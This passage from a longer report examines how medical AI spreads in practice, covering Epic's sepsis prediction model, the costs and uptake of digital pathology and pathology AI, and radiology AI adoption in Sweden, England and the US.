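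Researchers usually measure such a model by its AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). This is the chance that the model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient who develops sepsis than to one who does not. A perfect model scores 1, and random guessing scores 0.5. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that in early tests outside Epic, the first version's AUROC ranged from 0.47 at the worst site, no better than guessing, to 0.83.

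One likely reason is that the model used antibiotic orders as a predictor. A doctor who orders antibiotics often already suspects an infection, so the score could rise after the doctor had noticed the problem. The model also used the same fixed weights at every hospital, regardless of differences between their patients.

Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in 2022, replacing the fixed weights with a large set of decision trees that each hospital can tune on its own past patients. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) tested both versions on 227,091 hospital visits at four health systems. The first version's AUROC ranged from 0.65 to 0.84, and the second's from 0.82 to 0.92. The second version did better at every site.

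Most of its alerts are still false alarms. Wong and colleagues set the threshold at each site so that the model caught 60 per cent of sepsis cases. Between 7 and 14 per cent of the patients flagged by the first version had sepsis, compared with between 13 and 26 per cent for the second. Sepsis is rare, so even a small error rate among patients without it produces many false alerts. At MetroHealth in Cleveland, where the AUROC was highest, about 180 of every 10,000 patients in the study had sepsis. The model flagged 108 of them and about 4 per cent of the other 9,820, or 393 people, so about one alert in five was correct. The remaining 72 patients with sepsis got no alert.

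The figures also leave out some of the patients who most needed a warning. In the first hour of a visit, the second version cannot give a reliable score until a blood count result arrives. At the four health systems, between 10 and 30 per cent of patients with sepsis met the criteria for it before they had this result, so Wong and colleagues excluded them. For these patients, an earlier warning depends on how fast the hospital draws and tests blood.

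The first model's poor accuracy limited its benefit to patients but did not stop hospitals from installing it. Hospitals that used Epic's records could switch it on without much checking. Even in 2024, about a third of hospitals with predictive AI had not tested the accuracy of most of their models on their own patients (Everson et al.). Adoption figures for built-in tools are therefore weak evidence of how well the tools work.

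A better model did not quickly replace the old one either. In August 2025, nearly three years after the second version came out, Epic said that 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using it, while more than 100 organisations were still using the first. All of them had the record system that the new model needs. Wong and colleagues did not study why organisations kept the old version, but the four organisations they studied had all tuned the new one on their own data before switching, which requires staff with the skills to do it. Wong and colleagues also did not test whether the new model saves lives.

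## Digital pathology

Hospitals could switch on Epic's sepsis model because their record systems already held the data it needed. Most pathology laboratories lack the equivalent data because they still keep tissue on glass slides and don't make digital images of it. A few laboratories have worked from digital images for about ten years, and their experience gives some idea of how fast AI spreads once the images exist.

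### From biopsy to report

When a urologist biopsies a man for suspected prostate cancer, she takes several thin cores of tissue with a needle and preserves them in jars of formalin. Technicians in the pathology laboratory embed the cores in wax and cut slices three or four thousandths of a millimetre thick. They lay the slices on glass slides, stain them so that the cells stand out, and seal them under thin glass covers. They sort the slides by case and carry them to a pathologist, who examines them under a microscope.

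A pathologist who is unsure can order immunohistochemistry, an extra stain in which antibodies colour the cells that contain a particular protein. The case is on hold while technicians cut and stain another slice. The pathologist then writes the report in the laboratory information system, the software that tracks every sample, and the report goes to the patient's record.

A digital laboratory follows the same steps through the glass cover, then adds several more. *Being fully digital* (Stathonikos, Nguyen and colleagues, 2019) describes these steps at the University Medical Centre in Utrecht, the Netherlands. Technicians dry the slides on an air-blown table, because wet sealant can damage a scanner, then clean them and load them into racks. The scanner reads the barcode on each slide, picks one of ten settings to suit the stain, and photographs the tissue in about a minute. The image management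 system, which stores and displays the pictures, uses the barcode to find the case in the laboratory information system and files the image there. A technician compares the image with the slide and rescans it if tissue is missing or blurred. The pathologist then opens the case on a workstation with three screens.

Matias-Guiu, Temprana-Salvador and colleagues (2025), in *Implementing digital pathology*, visited eight large laboratories in five European countries and built a financial model from the data of seven. Their average laboratory handles about 56,000 cases a year at the start, and would need the following:

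| Component | What it does | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Scanners | Photograph each slide | €277,000 each, with five at the start |
| Image management system and its link to the laboratory information system | Displays images and files them under the right case | €276,000 to set up, then €73,000 to €137,000 a year |
| Storage and networks | Keep very large files within quick reach | €278,000 at the start, then about €155,000 a year |
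| Staff | Load scanners, check images and repeat failed scans | €50,000 a year for each extra technician |
| Validation | Pathologists check that they reach the same diagnoses on screen as on glass | No separate figure |

Scanners also have to keep up with the laboratory's output. The Utrecht laboratory produced up to 120 slides an hour at peak times, and in tests its three main scanners managed 43 an hour each, or 129 together. If one broke down at a busy time, the other two could not keep pace. The scanners gave off so much heat, noise and ozone that they needed their own room with extra ventilation. Their images blurred the detail in cell nuclei, so the laboratory adjusted the display and began cutting thinner tissue slices.

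Digital pathology also required a lot of storage. By the end of 2015, Utrecht's archive of more than 1.2 million scanned slides took up about 500 terabytes, or about 400 megabytes per slide. The laboratory has since scanned its diagnostic slides at twice the magnification, which quadruples the number of pixels.

A laboratory that goes digital still pays to cut and stain every slide, because a scanner needs a thin, stained slice to photograph. It also has to keep the slides afterwards. Hospitals that replaced X-ray film with digital detectors could stop buying and developing film, but a pathology laboratory saves little except microscopes, which the European model values at about €32,000 over seven years. A laboratory that scans only some of its slides may be worse off than one that scans all or none. According to the review article *Digital Pathology*, it pays for the digital system on top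 of reading glass slides.

### The American record since 2017

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved the first whole-slide imaging system for primary diagnosis, the Philips IntelliSite, in 2017, according to *Artificial intelligence in digital pathology*. Primary diagnosis is the reading on which the patient's report is based. Laboratories also use scanned slides for teaching, research, second opinions, and meetings where doctors from several specialties plan a patient's cancer treatment.

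The share of practices that scan slides rose from 20 per cent in 2022 to 28 per cent in 2024, according to the College of American Pathologists' *Download CAP’s Latest Pathology Workforce and Economic Trends*. The College reported 26 per cent for 2025, but this probably doesn't indicate a fall, because the figure comes from a different survey. The earlier figures come from a long-running survey of pathologists' work and pay. The 2025 survey went to practice leaders, and the College designed it to get exactly one answer from each practice. With 378 answers, sampling error alone could move the 2025 result by about four points either way.

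Only about 15 per cent of practices used digital images for primary diagnosis in 2025, eight years after the FDA's approval in 2017. Scanning of any kind spread by about four percentage points a year between 2022 and 2024, whereas adoption of electronic records rose by 14 points a year among hospitals eligible for HITECH payments. If approval had been the main obstacle, use should have climbed steeply after 2017.

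Approval may still explain part of the American lag. According to *Digital Pathology 2026*, a report from the health technology research firm KLAS, laboratories in France and the Netherlands are well ahead of American ones, partly because European regulators cleared a broader range of products. KLAS also mentions centralised health systems and an earlier start.

Companies that sell digital pathology expect adoption to speed up. In a CAP TODAY (2025) round table published that September, Nathan Buchbinder of the software company Proscia estimated adoption in American diagnostic practice at 15 to 20 per cent. He expected it to reach 25 to 30 per cent within 12 to 18 months and 40 to 50 per cent a year after that. He thought 30 to 50 per cent of the remaining laboratories had already started the process of adopting it. The College's next survey of practices, which began in the summer of 2026,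 should show whether his first forecast was right.

### How long it takes and whether it pays

Lisa-Jean Clifford's interviews with ten large American laboratories, published in CAP Today, show why a decision to go digital takes years to have an effect. Seven of the ten spent eight to twelve months choosing products, getting the budget approved and negotiating the contract. Two took about 18 months, and one took five years, largely because of the pandemic. Installation, connection to other systems and training then took from under a year to about 18 months. These figures exclude the time the laboratories spent deciding what they needed and whom to invite to bid.

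All ten laboratories reported problems with IT. Much of the variation in their timetables came from waiting for vendors to find staff to connect the various systems. The laboratories also complained about poor slides or scans, and about the cost of scanners and long-term storage. Two mentioned resistance from pathologists who thought the screen slowed them down. One laboratory tested this and found that its pathologists became faster on screen than on glass after about four months.

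The financial case is thin even for big laboratories. In the European model, an average laboratory spends €5.09 million over seven years and gets €5.29 million in benefits, so it would only break even if the benefits were 4 per cent lower. The extra cases that pathologists would have time to read, valued at the usual fees, account for €4.33 million of the benefits. Matias-Guiu and colleagues acknowledge that extra cases may not bring a laboratory more revenue, and a public laboratory with a fixed budget might get nothing for them. The other benefits would cover only about a fifth of the cost. Several of the researchers work for the drug company AstraZeneca and others for a consultancy, so the study is unlikely to be too pessimistic.

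The laboratories in the model are also the ones most likely to benefit financially. All eight that the researchers visited are part of major academic hospitals with many cases, and most had outside money from governments, the European Union or charities. Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center in New York, which produces more than 125,000 slides a month, expected to save $267,000 a year and to break even seven years after it began. A small practice has fewer cases over which to spread the cost of a scanner. Orly Ardon, who runs digital pathology at Memorial Sloan Kettering, told the CAP TODAY round table that she saw a growing divide between institutions and regions that could invest and those that could not.

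Digital slides are more useful to a laboratory that serves several hospitals, because staff don't have to drive glass slides between them. The pathology department in Antwerp switched to digital slides after a merger in 2021 left it serving hospitals on several sites. Electric motors spread in a similar way, going first into new factories whose owners had to choose a layout anyway.

### England and the Netherlands

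England has no national strategy for digital pathology. The Royal College of Pathologists (2025) told an inquiry into National Health Service (NHS) productivity that adoption was fragmented across 27 regional networks, and blamed high upfront costs and lack of space. Some NHS trusts, the organisations that run hospitals, have no laboratory information system that can support digital slides, and many of the systems in use are decades old. Trusts without a suitable system would have to replace their software before a scanner was much use to them.

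Where hospitals received funding, pathologists switched to digital slides quickly. University College London Hospitals started using them on 11 August 2025, together with two other London trusts and with money from a national NHS programme. According to UCLH (2025), within weeks its pathologists were using digital images in nearly 70 per cent of histopathology (tissue) cases. Some of them may also have looked at the glass slides, and the figure doesn't account for the months of preparation. Still, such a fast switch suggests that a lack of equipment had held these pathologists back more than habit or distrust.

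According to a 2024 NHS business case cited by the trade publication Dark Daily, pathology in Scotland and Northern Ireland was almost fully digital while England was still building its network. Scotland and England have the same medical device regulator, so device approval cannot explain the gap between them.

Utrecht's pathology department went digital without a financial case. The hospital had no extra budget for innovation, so the department worked out what it could afford over five years and invited bids within that limit. Running the system, including storage, cost less than 3 per cent of the department's yearly budget. The department had already been scanning slides for its archive for eight years, and the change took about six months, including the tender. For the first year it delivered every case both on glass and on screen, and let each group of specialists decide when to stop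 using glass. Specialists in children's diseases, blood and the brain were the most reluctant, because the scans did not show some of the details they needed.

Cases took 5.73 working days on average in 2016, down from 6.16 in 2015. The gain came entirely from the harder cases. The most complex ones finished almost two days sooner, while the two simplest categories, which made up two thirds of the total, took slightly longer. The comparison covers only one year before the change and one year after, and the department fixed other inefficiencies as it redesigned its work.

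Even in the Netherlands, only 16 of the 45 pathology laboratories had a scanner by 2019, and Stathonikos and colleagues described the use of scanners for primary diagnosis as relatively low.

### Does AI follow the scanners?

Utrecht's pathology department planned for AI when it bought its digital system in 2015. In *Implementation of Artificial Intelligence in Diagnostic Practice as a Next Step*, Flach, Fransen and colleagues (2022) report that it had diagnosed more than 95 per cent of its tissue cases on screen for six years. By then its pathologists had two AI tools in their viewer. One estimated how many tumour cells were multiplying, and the other, developed by the hospital, detected dividing cells. The department was evaluating two more tools, preparing to install a package for breast cancer and running two trials.

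For most of those years Utrecht had few diagnostic algorithms to buy, since the first were only just getting regulatory certificates in 2022. This explains much of the early delay, but less of the delay since. Matias-Guiu and colleagues count more than 50 diagnostic tools with European certification, yet most of their eight laboratories used only a few, often ones that came with the image management system. Separate AI products were expensive, and laboratories that had them usually relied on research grants or deals with the developers.

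The ten large American laboratories had gone further, since four of the five that had adopted AI used it for primary diagnosis. But all ten had begun digitising by 2019, and they rated AI as the least realised of the benefits they had hoped for. Such figures may also overstate adoption. In *Perspectives on Reducing Barriers to the Adoption of Digital and Computational Pathology*, Bessen, Alexander and colleagues (2025) surveyed 63 American pathologists and laboratory directors, all with some digital experience. Follow-up interviews showed that some had counted tools they used only for research or testing.

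England's digital pathology network has barely started using AI. The National Pathology Imaging Co-operative, based in Leeds, had connected 15 NHS sites by 2026 and planned to introduce diagnostic AI later that year, according to Digital Health's *National digital pathology network expands to 15 NHS sites* (2026).

*Practical implementation of AI in a non‐academic, non‐commercial Pathology laboratory* (Deman, Broeckx and colleagues, 2025) describes how the merged department in Antwerp moved faster, assessing 15 AI companies in 2021 and installing its first tool, for prostate biopsies, in 2023. Besides scanners, the department needed a separate server to send images to the developer's cloud through an encrypted connection. It also had its other software rewritten so that the right slides went to the right tool and the results came back into the report. It completed two formal privacy risk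 assessments, removed patients' names from the slide labels and consulted patients' representatives. It may have to repeat much of the privacy paperwork for each new supplier.

Utrecht faced a different technical problem. Software should finish its analysis before the pathologist opens the case, but a scanned slide can contain ten billion pixels, and the computer must select which slides to analyse. If the case records do not identify the tissue clearly enough, the laboratory must pay for the computing power to run the software on every slide that might qualify. A laboratory that is ready to read slides on screen can therefore still be unready for AI. In Bessen and colleagues' survey, laboratories with experience of AI complained most about platforms that did not work together and similar algorithms that gave different answers.

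Testing an algorithm took those laboratories an average of five months and 4.4 full-time-equivalent staff, or about 22 person-months if all of them worked on it throughout. Antwerp did much less, running its prostate tool on 20 past cases, and all 20 results matched the known diagnoses. A tool that got one case in ten wrong would still pass such a test 12 per cent of the time (0.9²⁰ ≈ 0.12). Deman and colleagues accepted the small sample because the pathologist sees the original image as well as the software's markings and makes the final decision.

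### What AI saves in a digital laboratory

Much of the AI sold for pathology helps find cancer, and its most measurable benefit is fewer extra stains. The two Utrecht trials tested this in routine work, with the department switching between reading with and without AI every two weeks.

The first trial covered sentinel lymph nodes, the nodes that breast cancer usually reaches first. *Clinical implementation of artificial-intelligence-assisted detection of breast cancer metastases* (van Dooijeweert, Flach and colleagues, 2024) compared 100 specimens read with AI and 90 read without. Dutch guidelines require extra stains whenever a pathologist finds no cancer on the ordinary slides, so AI can save stains by pointing out a small tumour that the pathologist would have missed. Pathologists with AI needed the stains to find 40 per cent of the cases with cancer cells, against 44 per cent without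 AI, a difference that could easily be chance. After adjusting for tumour size, because tumours were smaller in the AI group, the reduction was 32 per cent and statistically significant. AI also cut the time spent on the ordinary slides from 6 minutes 4 seconds to 3 minutes 41 seconds per specimen, based on only 27 timings.

The saving on stains was about €3,000, and the whole trial spent about €33,000 on them. Most of that money went on specimens with no cancer, which the guidelines require laboratories to stain with or without AI. On its own, the software found all 17 of the largest tumour deposits and 23 of the 24 middle-sized ones, but only 8 of 18 cases with a few isolated cells, which seldom affect treatment. Skipping the stains whenever the software found nothing could save several times more, but doctors would occasionally miss a tumour. The department decided against this for safety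 reasons.

Flach, van Dooijeweert and colleagues (2025), in *Prospective Clinical Implementation of Paige Prostate Detect Artificial Intelligence Assistance*, report the second trial, of prostate biopsies from 82 patients. AI cut the use of extra stains per detected cancer by 45 per cent, which saved 34 stains at €50 each, or €1,700. Pathologists took a median of 139 seconds per slide with AI and 112 without, a difference that could be due to chance. With AI, 80 per cent of them were confident in their diagnoses, compared with 56 per cent without it.

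Antwerp compared 2024, its first year with prostate AI, with 2023. After a three-month adjustment period, extra stains per case fell from 2.89 to 2.13, about a quarter, though the paper rounds it to a third. Reports took about seven hours longer during the adjustment and about nine hours less afterwards. More prostate specialists were on site in early 2023, so the AI may not account for all of these changes.

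The largest evaluation took place in England. In *An evaluation of artificial intelligence assisted prostate biopsy reporting*, Browning, Colling and colleagues (2026), some of whom were Paige employees, tested the company's software at three NHS trusts. The review *Robot-assisted biopsy* summarises the results from 1,613 cases. A second look with AI changed the diagnosis or the tumour's grade in 5.4 per cent of patients, and in 1.3 per cent the change could have affected their care. Reports came 30 hours sooner when pathologists used AI from the start. The University of Oxford's *Study shows AI can be safely deployed in NHS prostate cancer diagnosis* (2026) reports more cautiously that some centres were faster.

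Most of these benefits go to patients or the wider health system, but the laboratory pays for the software. Van Dooijeweert and colleagues estimate that AI would save a laboratory €1,500 to €3,500 for every 100 sentinel node specimens, or €15 to €35 each. Prices for pathology AI start at around £1 a slide plus at least £15,000 to connect it to the laboratory's software, according to *Artificial intelligence in genitourinary pathology*. A specimen in the Utrecht trial had about nine slides, so at that price the software would cost roughly €10 per specimen and reduce the saving to between €5 and €25. Even at €25 each, a laboratory would need about 700 specimens to recover the connection fee, which would take more than two years at the trial's rate of around 280 a year. Other products may cost less, and one connection may serve several tools.

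The time saved is also small. Saving 2 minutes 23 seconds on each of 280 specimens a year gives pathologists about 11 hours. In 2022, Flach, Fransen and colleagues predicted that pathologists would probably just go home earlier, because the savings would rarely be large enough for a department to employ fewer of them.

### Payment, approval and accuracy as rival brakes

American insurers pay almost nothing extra for digital pathology. Laboratories have billing codes for it, but according to Bessen and colleagues the codes either pay no more than those for glass slides or have no fee attached. Practices have little spare money to cover the extra cost. *CAP members, access new pathology leaders survey results* (2026) reports that 71 per cent of respondents to the College of American Pathologists' 2025 survey said lower payments had hurt them over the previous two years. Lack of payment therefore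 slows the spread of AI by discouraging laboratories from buying scanners, and then from buying software to use with them.

In some payment systems, a laboratory can lose money by using AI to avoid unnecessary stains. Belgian insurers pay for extra stains but not for AI, so each stain avoided reduces a laboratory's income if the fee is higher than the cost of the stain. The Antwerp laboratory adopted the tool anyway and avoided about 280 stains in the last nine months of 2024, so a poor incentive does not always prevent adoption. In Utrecht, avoiding stains can save the laboratory money, because the stains can cost more than the whole payment for a specimen.

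Approval seems a weaker explanation in Europe, where laboratories use few of the certified tools, but it may matter more in the United States. In *Deployment of Artificial Intelligence in Clinical Oral Pathology*, Fathima, Narendran and colleagues (2026) describe systems with regulatory clearance as still the exception in both places, and note that many algorithms do worse on slides from laboratories with different scanners or stains. They also cite a pooled analysis of 100 studies in which AI detected 96.3 per cent of tumours and correctly identified 93.3 per cent of healthy tissue, though many of those studies had a moderate or high risk of bias. They think the main obstacle to routine use is how few laboratories scan their slides, not the algorithms' accuracy alone.

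If one counts laboratories, equipping more of them could raise AI use in the United States further than increasing uptake among those already equipped. If four in ten practices that are ready for AI in primary diagnosis use it, as in Clifford's interviews, equipping the practices that aren't ready could raise use from 6 to 40 per cent, while full uptake among the ready ones would raise it only to 15. Counting cases gives a different answer. Utrecht handled about 28,000 tissue cases in 2016, so the sentinel nodes in its trial made up about 1 per cent of a year's work. A laboratory that is almost fully digital but uses AI on a few per cent of its cases would gain far more from better tools and payment for them than from another scanner.

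Payment may change first for software that helps doctors choose drugs. American pathologists surveyed by Bessen and colleagues valued AI most for measuring proteins that are hard to score by eye, including one that helps decide which patients get certain cancer drugs. Michael Rivers of the drug and diagnostics company Roche told the CAP TODAY round table that he expected AI tests for choosing treatments to reach the market by about August 2027. If a prescription depended on such a test, insurers would have a reason to pay for the test. Bessen and colleagues suggest that a laboratory could offer such tests with a scanner and a routine for using it, without a full digital archive. A practice with no scanner could post its slides to a laboratory that has one.

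## Radiology, where images were digital before AI arrived

A pathology laboratory has to start making digital images before it can use AI on them. Most radiology departments had already made that change by about 2010, for reasons unrelated to AI. Image-recognition software later improved sharply, and developers could apply it to X-rays and tissue slides at about the same time. Comparing the two specialties therefore comes close to the test suggested earlier, in which a new technology reaches ready and unready sites together.

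### From film to shared archives

For most of the twentieth century, a hospital X-ray was a sheet of film. Technicians developed it in chemicals, a radiologist held it against a light box, and a clerk filed it in a film library. If a surgeon had borrowed the film, nobody else could see it.

Computed tomography (CT), which hospitals began using in the early 1970s, produces images that are digital from the start, because a computer calculates each one from many X-ray measurements. But each manufacturer stored images in its own format, and hospitals often printed them on film. The American College of Radiology and the manufacturers' trade association published a common standard in 1985 and reissued it in 1993 as Digital Imaging and Communications in Medicine (DICOM). A DICOM file holds the image together with the patient's details, the type of scan and the machine's settings. The standard also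 specifies how machines send images to each other.

DICOM made it practical to build a picture archiving and communication system (PACS), a shared store that sends any image to any workstation in the hospital. Hospitals experimented with these systems in the 1980s and installed them widely from the late 1990s. The NHS had equipped all of England's acute hospital trusts with them by the end of 2007. Hospitals with PACS no longer needed film or film libraries.

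### Few products for twenty years, then hundreds

In *Clinical Specialty Expansion of AI-Enabled and Machine Learning–Enabled Medical Devices*, Lee and Youn (2026) counted every AI device that the FDA had authorised by the end of 2025.

| | Radiology devices | Pathology devices | All devices | Radiology's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1995–2015 | 15 | 2 | 42 | 36% |
| 2016–2019 | 118 | 0 | 190 | 62% |
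| 2020–2022 | 347 | 1 | 406 | 85% |
| 2023–2025 | 614 | 6 | 792 | 78% |

Radiology had its standard file format by 1993 but gained only 15 AI devices by 2015, probably because the software was not yet capable enough. Products multiplied after developers adopted deep learning, in which software learns to recognise patterns from large numbers of examples. Hospital archives already held millions of images suitable for training. Pathology had access to the same methods but gained only seven devices in the ten years after 2015.

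Radiology accounted for 76 per cent of authorised AI devices in December 2024, and pathology for less than 0.5 per cent, according to *A quantitative study of pathologists’ perceptions towards artificial intelligence-assisted diagnostic system* (Ye, Lu and colleagues, 2025). By September 2026 the FDA's list had grown to 1,614 entries, and radiology's share was still 76 per cent, according to IntuitionLabs' *FDA-Approved AI Medical Devices List* (2026).

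Digital images explain only part of this gap. About 96 per cent of the devices reached the market through a route called 510(k), which requires the manufacturer to show that a product is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. Radiology has many earlier products to compare with, whereas a new kind of device may need a slower route called De Novo. In Innolitics' *Q2 2026 AI/ML FDA Clearances and De Novos*, the median ordinary 510(k) application took 170.5 days, while the two De Novo devices took 328 and 485. Radiology also had large equipment manufacturers that could add AI to scanners they already sold. Of the devices from large, long-established companies, 93 per cent were for radiology.

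### How many departments use AI, and for what

In the United Kingdom, 75 per cent of radiology departments used AI in 2025, up from 69 per cent in 2024, according to the Royal College of Radiologists' *AI underused where it could deliver significant productivity gains, says RCR*. The most common use, in 58 per cent of departments, was to point out features of interest on scans. Only 13 per cent used AI for staff rotas. AuntMinnieEurope's *More work than relief* reports from the same census that 11 per cent used it to draft reports. Of those departments, 24 per cent said it had reduced their workload, the highest share for any use in radiology.

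American figures vary by subspecialty. *Current State of Artificial Intelligence Adoption and Implementation in Neuroradiology Departments* (Wintermark, Allen and colleagues, 2026) found that 81 per cent of the departments surveyed used AI, mainly for stroke. Respondents saw little effect on their workload. Among 215 breast radiologists, 47 per cent had adopted AI to detect cancer, according to AuntMinnie's *AI tools may not meet breast radiologists' expectations in practice*. About 35 per cent of users said it had reduced the share of women they called back for more tests, whereas 59 per cent of non-users expected it to. For burnout, 29 per cent of users reported a reduction and 56 per cent of non-users expected one. These gaps suggest that non-users expect too much, though they don't prove that anyone was disappointed, because users and non-users are different people.

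A department counts as a user even if it runs AI on only one kind of scan. Data from a network of 20 centres, which Antonopoulos describes in the daily bulletin of the Radiological Society of North America, give a better idea of routine use. In that network, 91 per cent of radiologists had used AI, and the software had processed nearly 400,000 studies, mostly of bones and joints, between January 2021 and June 2025.

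Radiology is much readier for AI than pathology, and a much larger share of its departments use it. One would expect this if a lack of digital images were the main thing slowing adoption in pathology. But widespread adoption in radiology has not saved much time.

### Breast screening in Sweden

The strongest evidence that AI can save radiologists' time comes from breast screening. Two radiologists normally read each mammogram in Sweden's screening programme. The Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence (MASAI) trial randomly assigned women to this double reading or to reading with AI support.

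In the AI group, a program called Transpara scored each examination from 1 to 10. One radiologist read the examinations scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10, according to *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*. The program also gave the radiologists decision support as they read.

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, gives the interim results for the first 80,033 women. Radiologists with AI found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.1 under double reading, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. They recalled 2.2 per cent of women for more tests, compared with 2.0 per cent under double reading. The false-positive rate was 1.5 per cent in both groups.

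Later results were stronger. According to *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, an expert position paper, AI support raised detection from 5.0 to 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women and cut the reading workload by 44 per cent. Double reading 100 examinations takes 200 readings, and a 44 per cent cut leaves 112, so roughly nine in ten examinations needed only one reader.

Finding more cancers helps patients only if those cancers would otherwise have caused harm. Most of the extra cancers were small and invasive and had not reached the lymph nodes, so the position paper describes a real benefit as more likely than overdiagnosis. Another check is the number of interval cancers, those diagnosed between a clear screening result and the next screening, which was 12 per cent lower with AI. The difference was not statistically significant, but the trial's aim was to show that AI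 did no worse.

Much of the time saved depends on the Swedish rule that two people read each mammogram. In the United States, one radiologist usually reads each one, so there is no second reading for the same software to replace.

### Installing chest AI in England

In July 2023 NHS England launched a £21 million programme to put AI for chest X-rays and CT scans into 66 of the country's 124 acute hospital trusts, grouped into 12 regional networks. The trusts already had digital images, and the programme gave them an average of about £318,000 each. Ramsay, Crellin and colleagues (2025), in *Procurement and early deployment of artificial intelligence tools for chest diagnostics*, studied ten of the networks by interviewing 51 people, observing 57 meetings and other activities, and reading 166 documents.

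NHS England expected the networks to sign contracts by November 2023 and trusts to start using the software in December. Ramsay and colleagues studied three networks most closely, and these signed in March, May and September 2024. The software was in clinical use at 24 of the 66 trusts by November 2024 and at 43 by June 2025, a year and a half after the planned start. The large American pathology laboratories described earlier took about as long to buy and install entire digital systems.

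Choosing a supplier was slow. Each network received between four and nine bids, and some members of the selection panels doubted they knew enough about AI to tell the bids apart. Sixteen suppliers competed, but the ten networks chose only two. Losing companies asked for explanations, alleged bias and in some cases brought legal challenges. The networks also had no authority to sign contracts for their member trusts, so some appointed a lead trust to handle the contract and others left each trust to sign its own.

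The trusts then had to connect the software to their image archives and to the radiology information systems that manage bookings and reports. These systems differed between trusts, so technicians often had to repeat the work at each one. One network had already standardised its systems and avoided this. Another used the programme to move its trusts to a common archive, which delayed this tool but may make later ones easier to add.

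Approval within each trust caused more delay. Trusts had their own forms for data protection and patient safety, and many could not or would not accept another trust's paperwork. Some approval committees did not meet often. Trusts with a dedicated project manager got through approval more easily than those that left the job to busy clinical staff.

Radiologists had to finish their own assessment before looking at the AI's findings, although the software could move urgent scans up the queue. Under this rule, the software can catch something the radiologist missed or speed up an urgent diagnosis, but it can't shorten the reading itself. Because of the delays, Ramsay and colleagues couldn't study how the software affected care or costs. *Implementation, Experiences, Impact, and Costs of Artificial Intelligence in Chest Diagnostics* is the protocol for a second evaluation that will study both.

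### What still slows radiology AI

Payment is an institutional condition, and cost was the most common barrier in the survey of 215 breast radiologists, at 53 per cent. It also came first among 93 American imaging managers surveyed by the Society for Imaging Informatics in Medicine (SIIM, 2026), although only 29 per cent of them chose it. The data company MedScout says that insurers' payments determine which imaging tools spread widely (Imaging Technology News, *MedScout Releases '27 Radiology Market Outlook*, 2026).

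If a hospital gets the same fee for a scan with or without AI, the software has to pay for itself by saving time or bringing in more patients. More than three quarters of organisations that use radiology AI have no clear figure for their financial return, according to *Most organizations using AI for radiology are unsure of its ROI* in Radiology Business. Most of their leaders still thought the effect had been positive or neutral.

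Liability, another institutional condition, is harder to measure. Senior doctors in the English programme worried about who would be accountable if the AI missed a disease, and their training did not resolve this. In the American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026), 88 per cent of 1,692 doctors across all specialties said evidence of safety and effectiveness was important for adoption, and clear rules on liability for errors were also among the conditions. English hospitals let AI advise but not decide, as we would expect if liability were the main obstacle. But British regulation also treats these tools as decision support, so this arrangement doesn't show that fear of lawsuits is responsible.

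Most tools are also limited in capability, and are too narrow to replace much of a radiologist's work. A program might look only for bleeding in the brain, while the radiologist has to report on everything visible in the scan. Adding more programs creates more false alarms. If ten programs each wrongly flag 5 per cent of normal scans, and their errors are independent, about 40 per cent of normal scans will have at least one false alarm (1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.40). In Imaging Technology News' *Can AI Solve Radiology’s Efficiency Crisis?* (2026), Curtis Langlotz of Stanford University says that detection tools can slow radiologists down because someone has to check every finding.

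Software that drafts the whole report could save more time. In November 2026 Harrison.ai announced that its report-drafting software had received the FDA's Breakthrough Device Designation (*Harrison.ai Receives FDA Breakthrough Device Designation*, 2026). This status speeds up the FDA's review but does not authorise the company to sell the product. In August the FDA (2026) was still asking for comments on how to regulate generative AI devices, so the need for approval may hold back these tools more than it held back the narrow ones.

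Software may also perform worse at a hospital whose patients or scanners differ from those its developers used. Evidence that could settle this is scarce. Lunde (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, linked only 34 of the 1,357 devices to registered prospective trials. Most of the studies were observational, with small groups of similar patients. This is a reason to expect weaker results elsewhere, but the studies don't show how much weaker.

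Changing the software version can also change the results. The study of Transpara versions tested two on past mammograms from Norway. The newer version gave its top score to 93.5 per cent of the cancers that radiologists had found at screening, compared with 87.1 per cent for the older version, the one used in MASAI. Both gave the top score to about 45 per cent of interval cancers.

Connecting each tool to the hospital's systems is the one remaining obstacle that is clearly a matter of infrastructure. In the neuroradiology survey by Wintermark and colleagues, integration was one of the main barriers to adoption, along with cost and limited evidence that the tools work. If 66 trusts each connected ten tools separately, they would need 660 connections, but with a shared platform they would need only 76, one for each trust and one for each tool. The British government has announced a pilot of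 such a platform, according to *Adoption, orchestration, and deployment of artificial intelligence within the National Health Service*. A shared platform would remove much of the repeated technical work, but not the separate approval committees.

### What happened to radiologists

In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, one of the researchers who developed deep learning, said people should stop training radiologists because software would outperform them within five years, or perhaps ten. Ten years later, many countries have too few radiologists. In the United States, radiology is still one of the best-paid medical specialties, and hospitals are buying AI to add capacity rather than replace radiologists, according to MedScout.

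Britain's radiologist workforce grew by 4.7 per cent in 2024, but demand for CT and MRI scans grew by 8 per cent, according to the Royal College of Radiologists' *Clinical Radiology 2024 Workforce Census*. Scan demand per radiologist therefore rose by about 3 per cent. *UK radiology workforce gap widens* reports that by 2025 the country was short of more than 2,300 full-time consultant radiologists, or 32 per cent of the number it needed, and that the College expected the shortage to reach 40 per cent by 2030.

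To close a 32 per cent gap through productivity alone, each radiologist would have to do about 47 per cent more work (1 ÷ 0.68 ≈ 1.47). The saving in MASAI applies only to reading screening mammograms, though it would be enough if it applied to everything radiologists do. Radiologists also interpret complex scans and perform minimally invasive procedures, and the tools most departments use have not noticeably reduced that work.

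The prediction was closer to the truth about accuracy on some narrow tasks than about jobs. Radiology training in Britain takes about five years, so if hospitals had stopped training radiologists in 2016, the shortage would be worse now. Despite the shortage, 36 per cent of British radiology departments had a freeze on hiring radiologists in 2025, up from 19 per cent in 2024, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *RCR releases latest data on workforce*. Tight budgets are a likelier cause than AI, since the same departments were struggling to keep up with demand.

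## Driverless taxis

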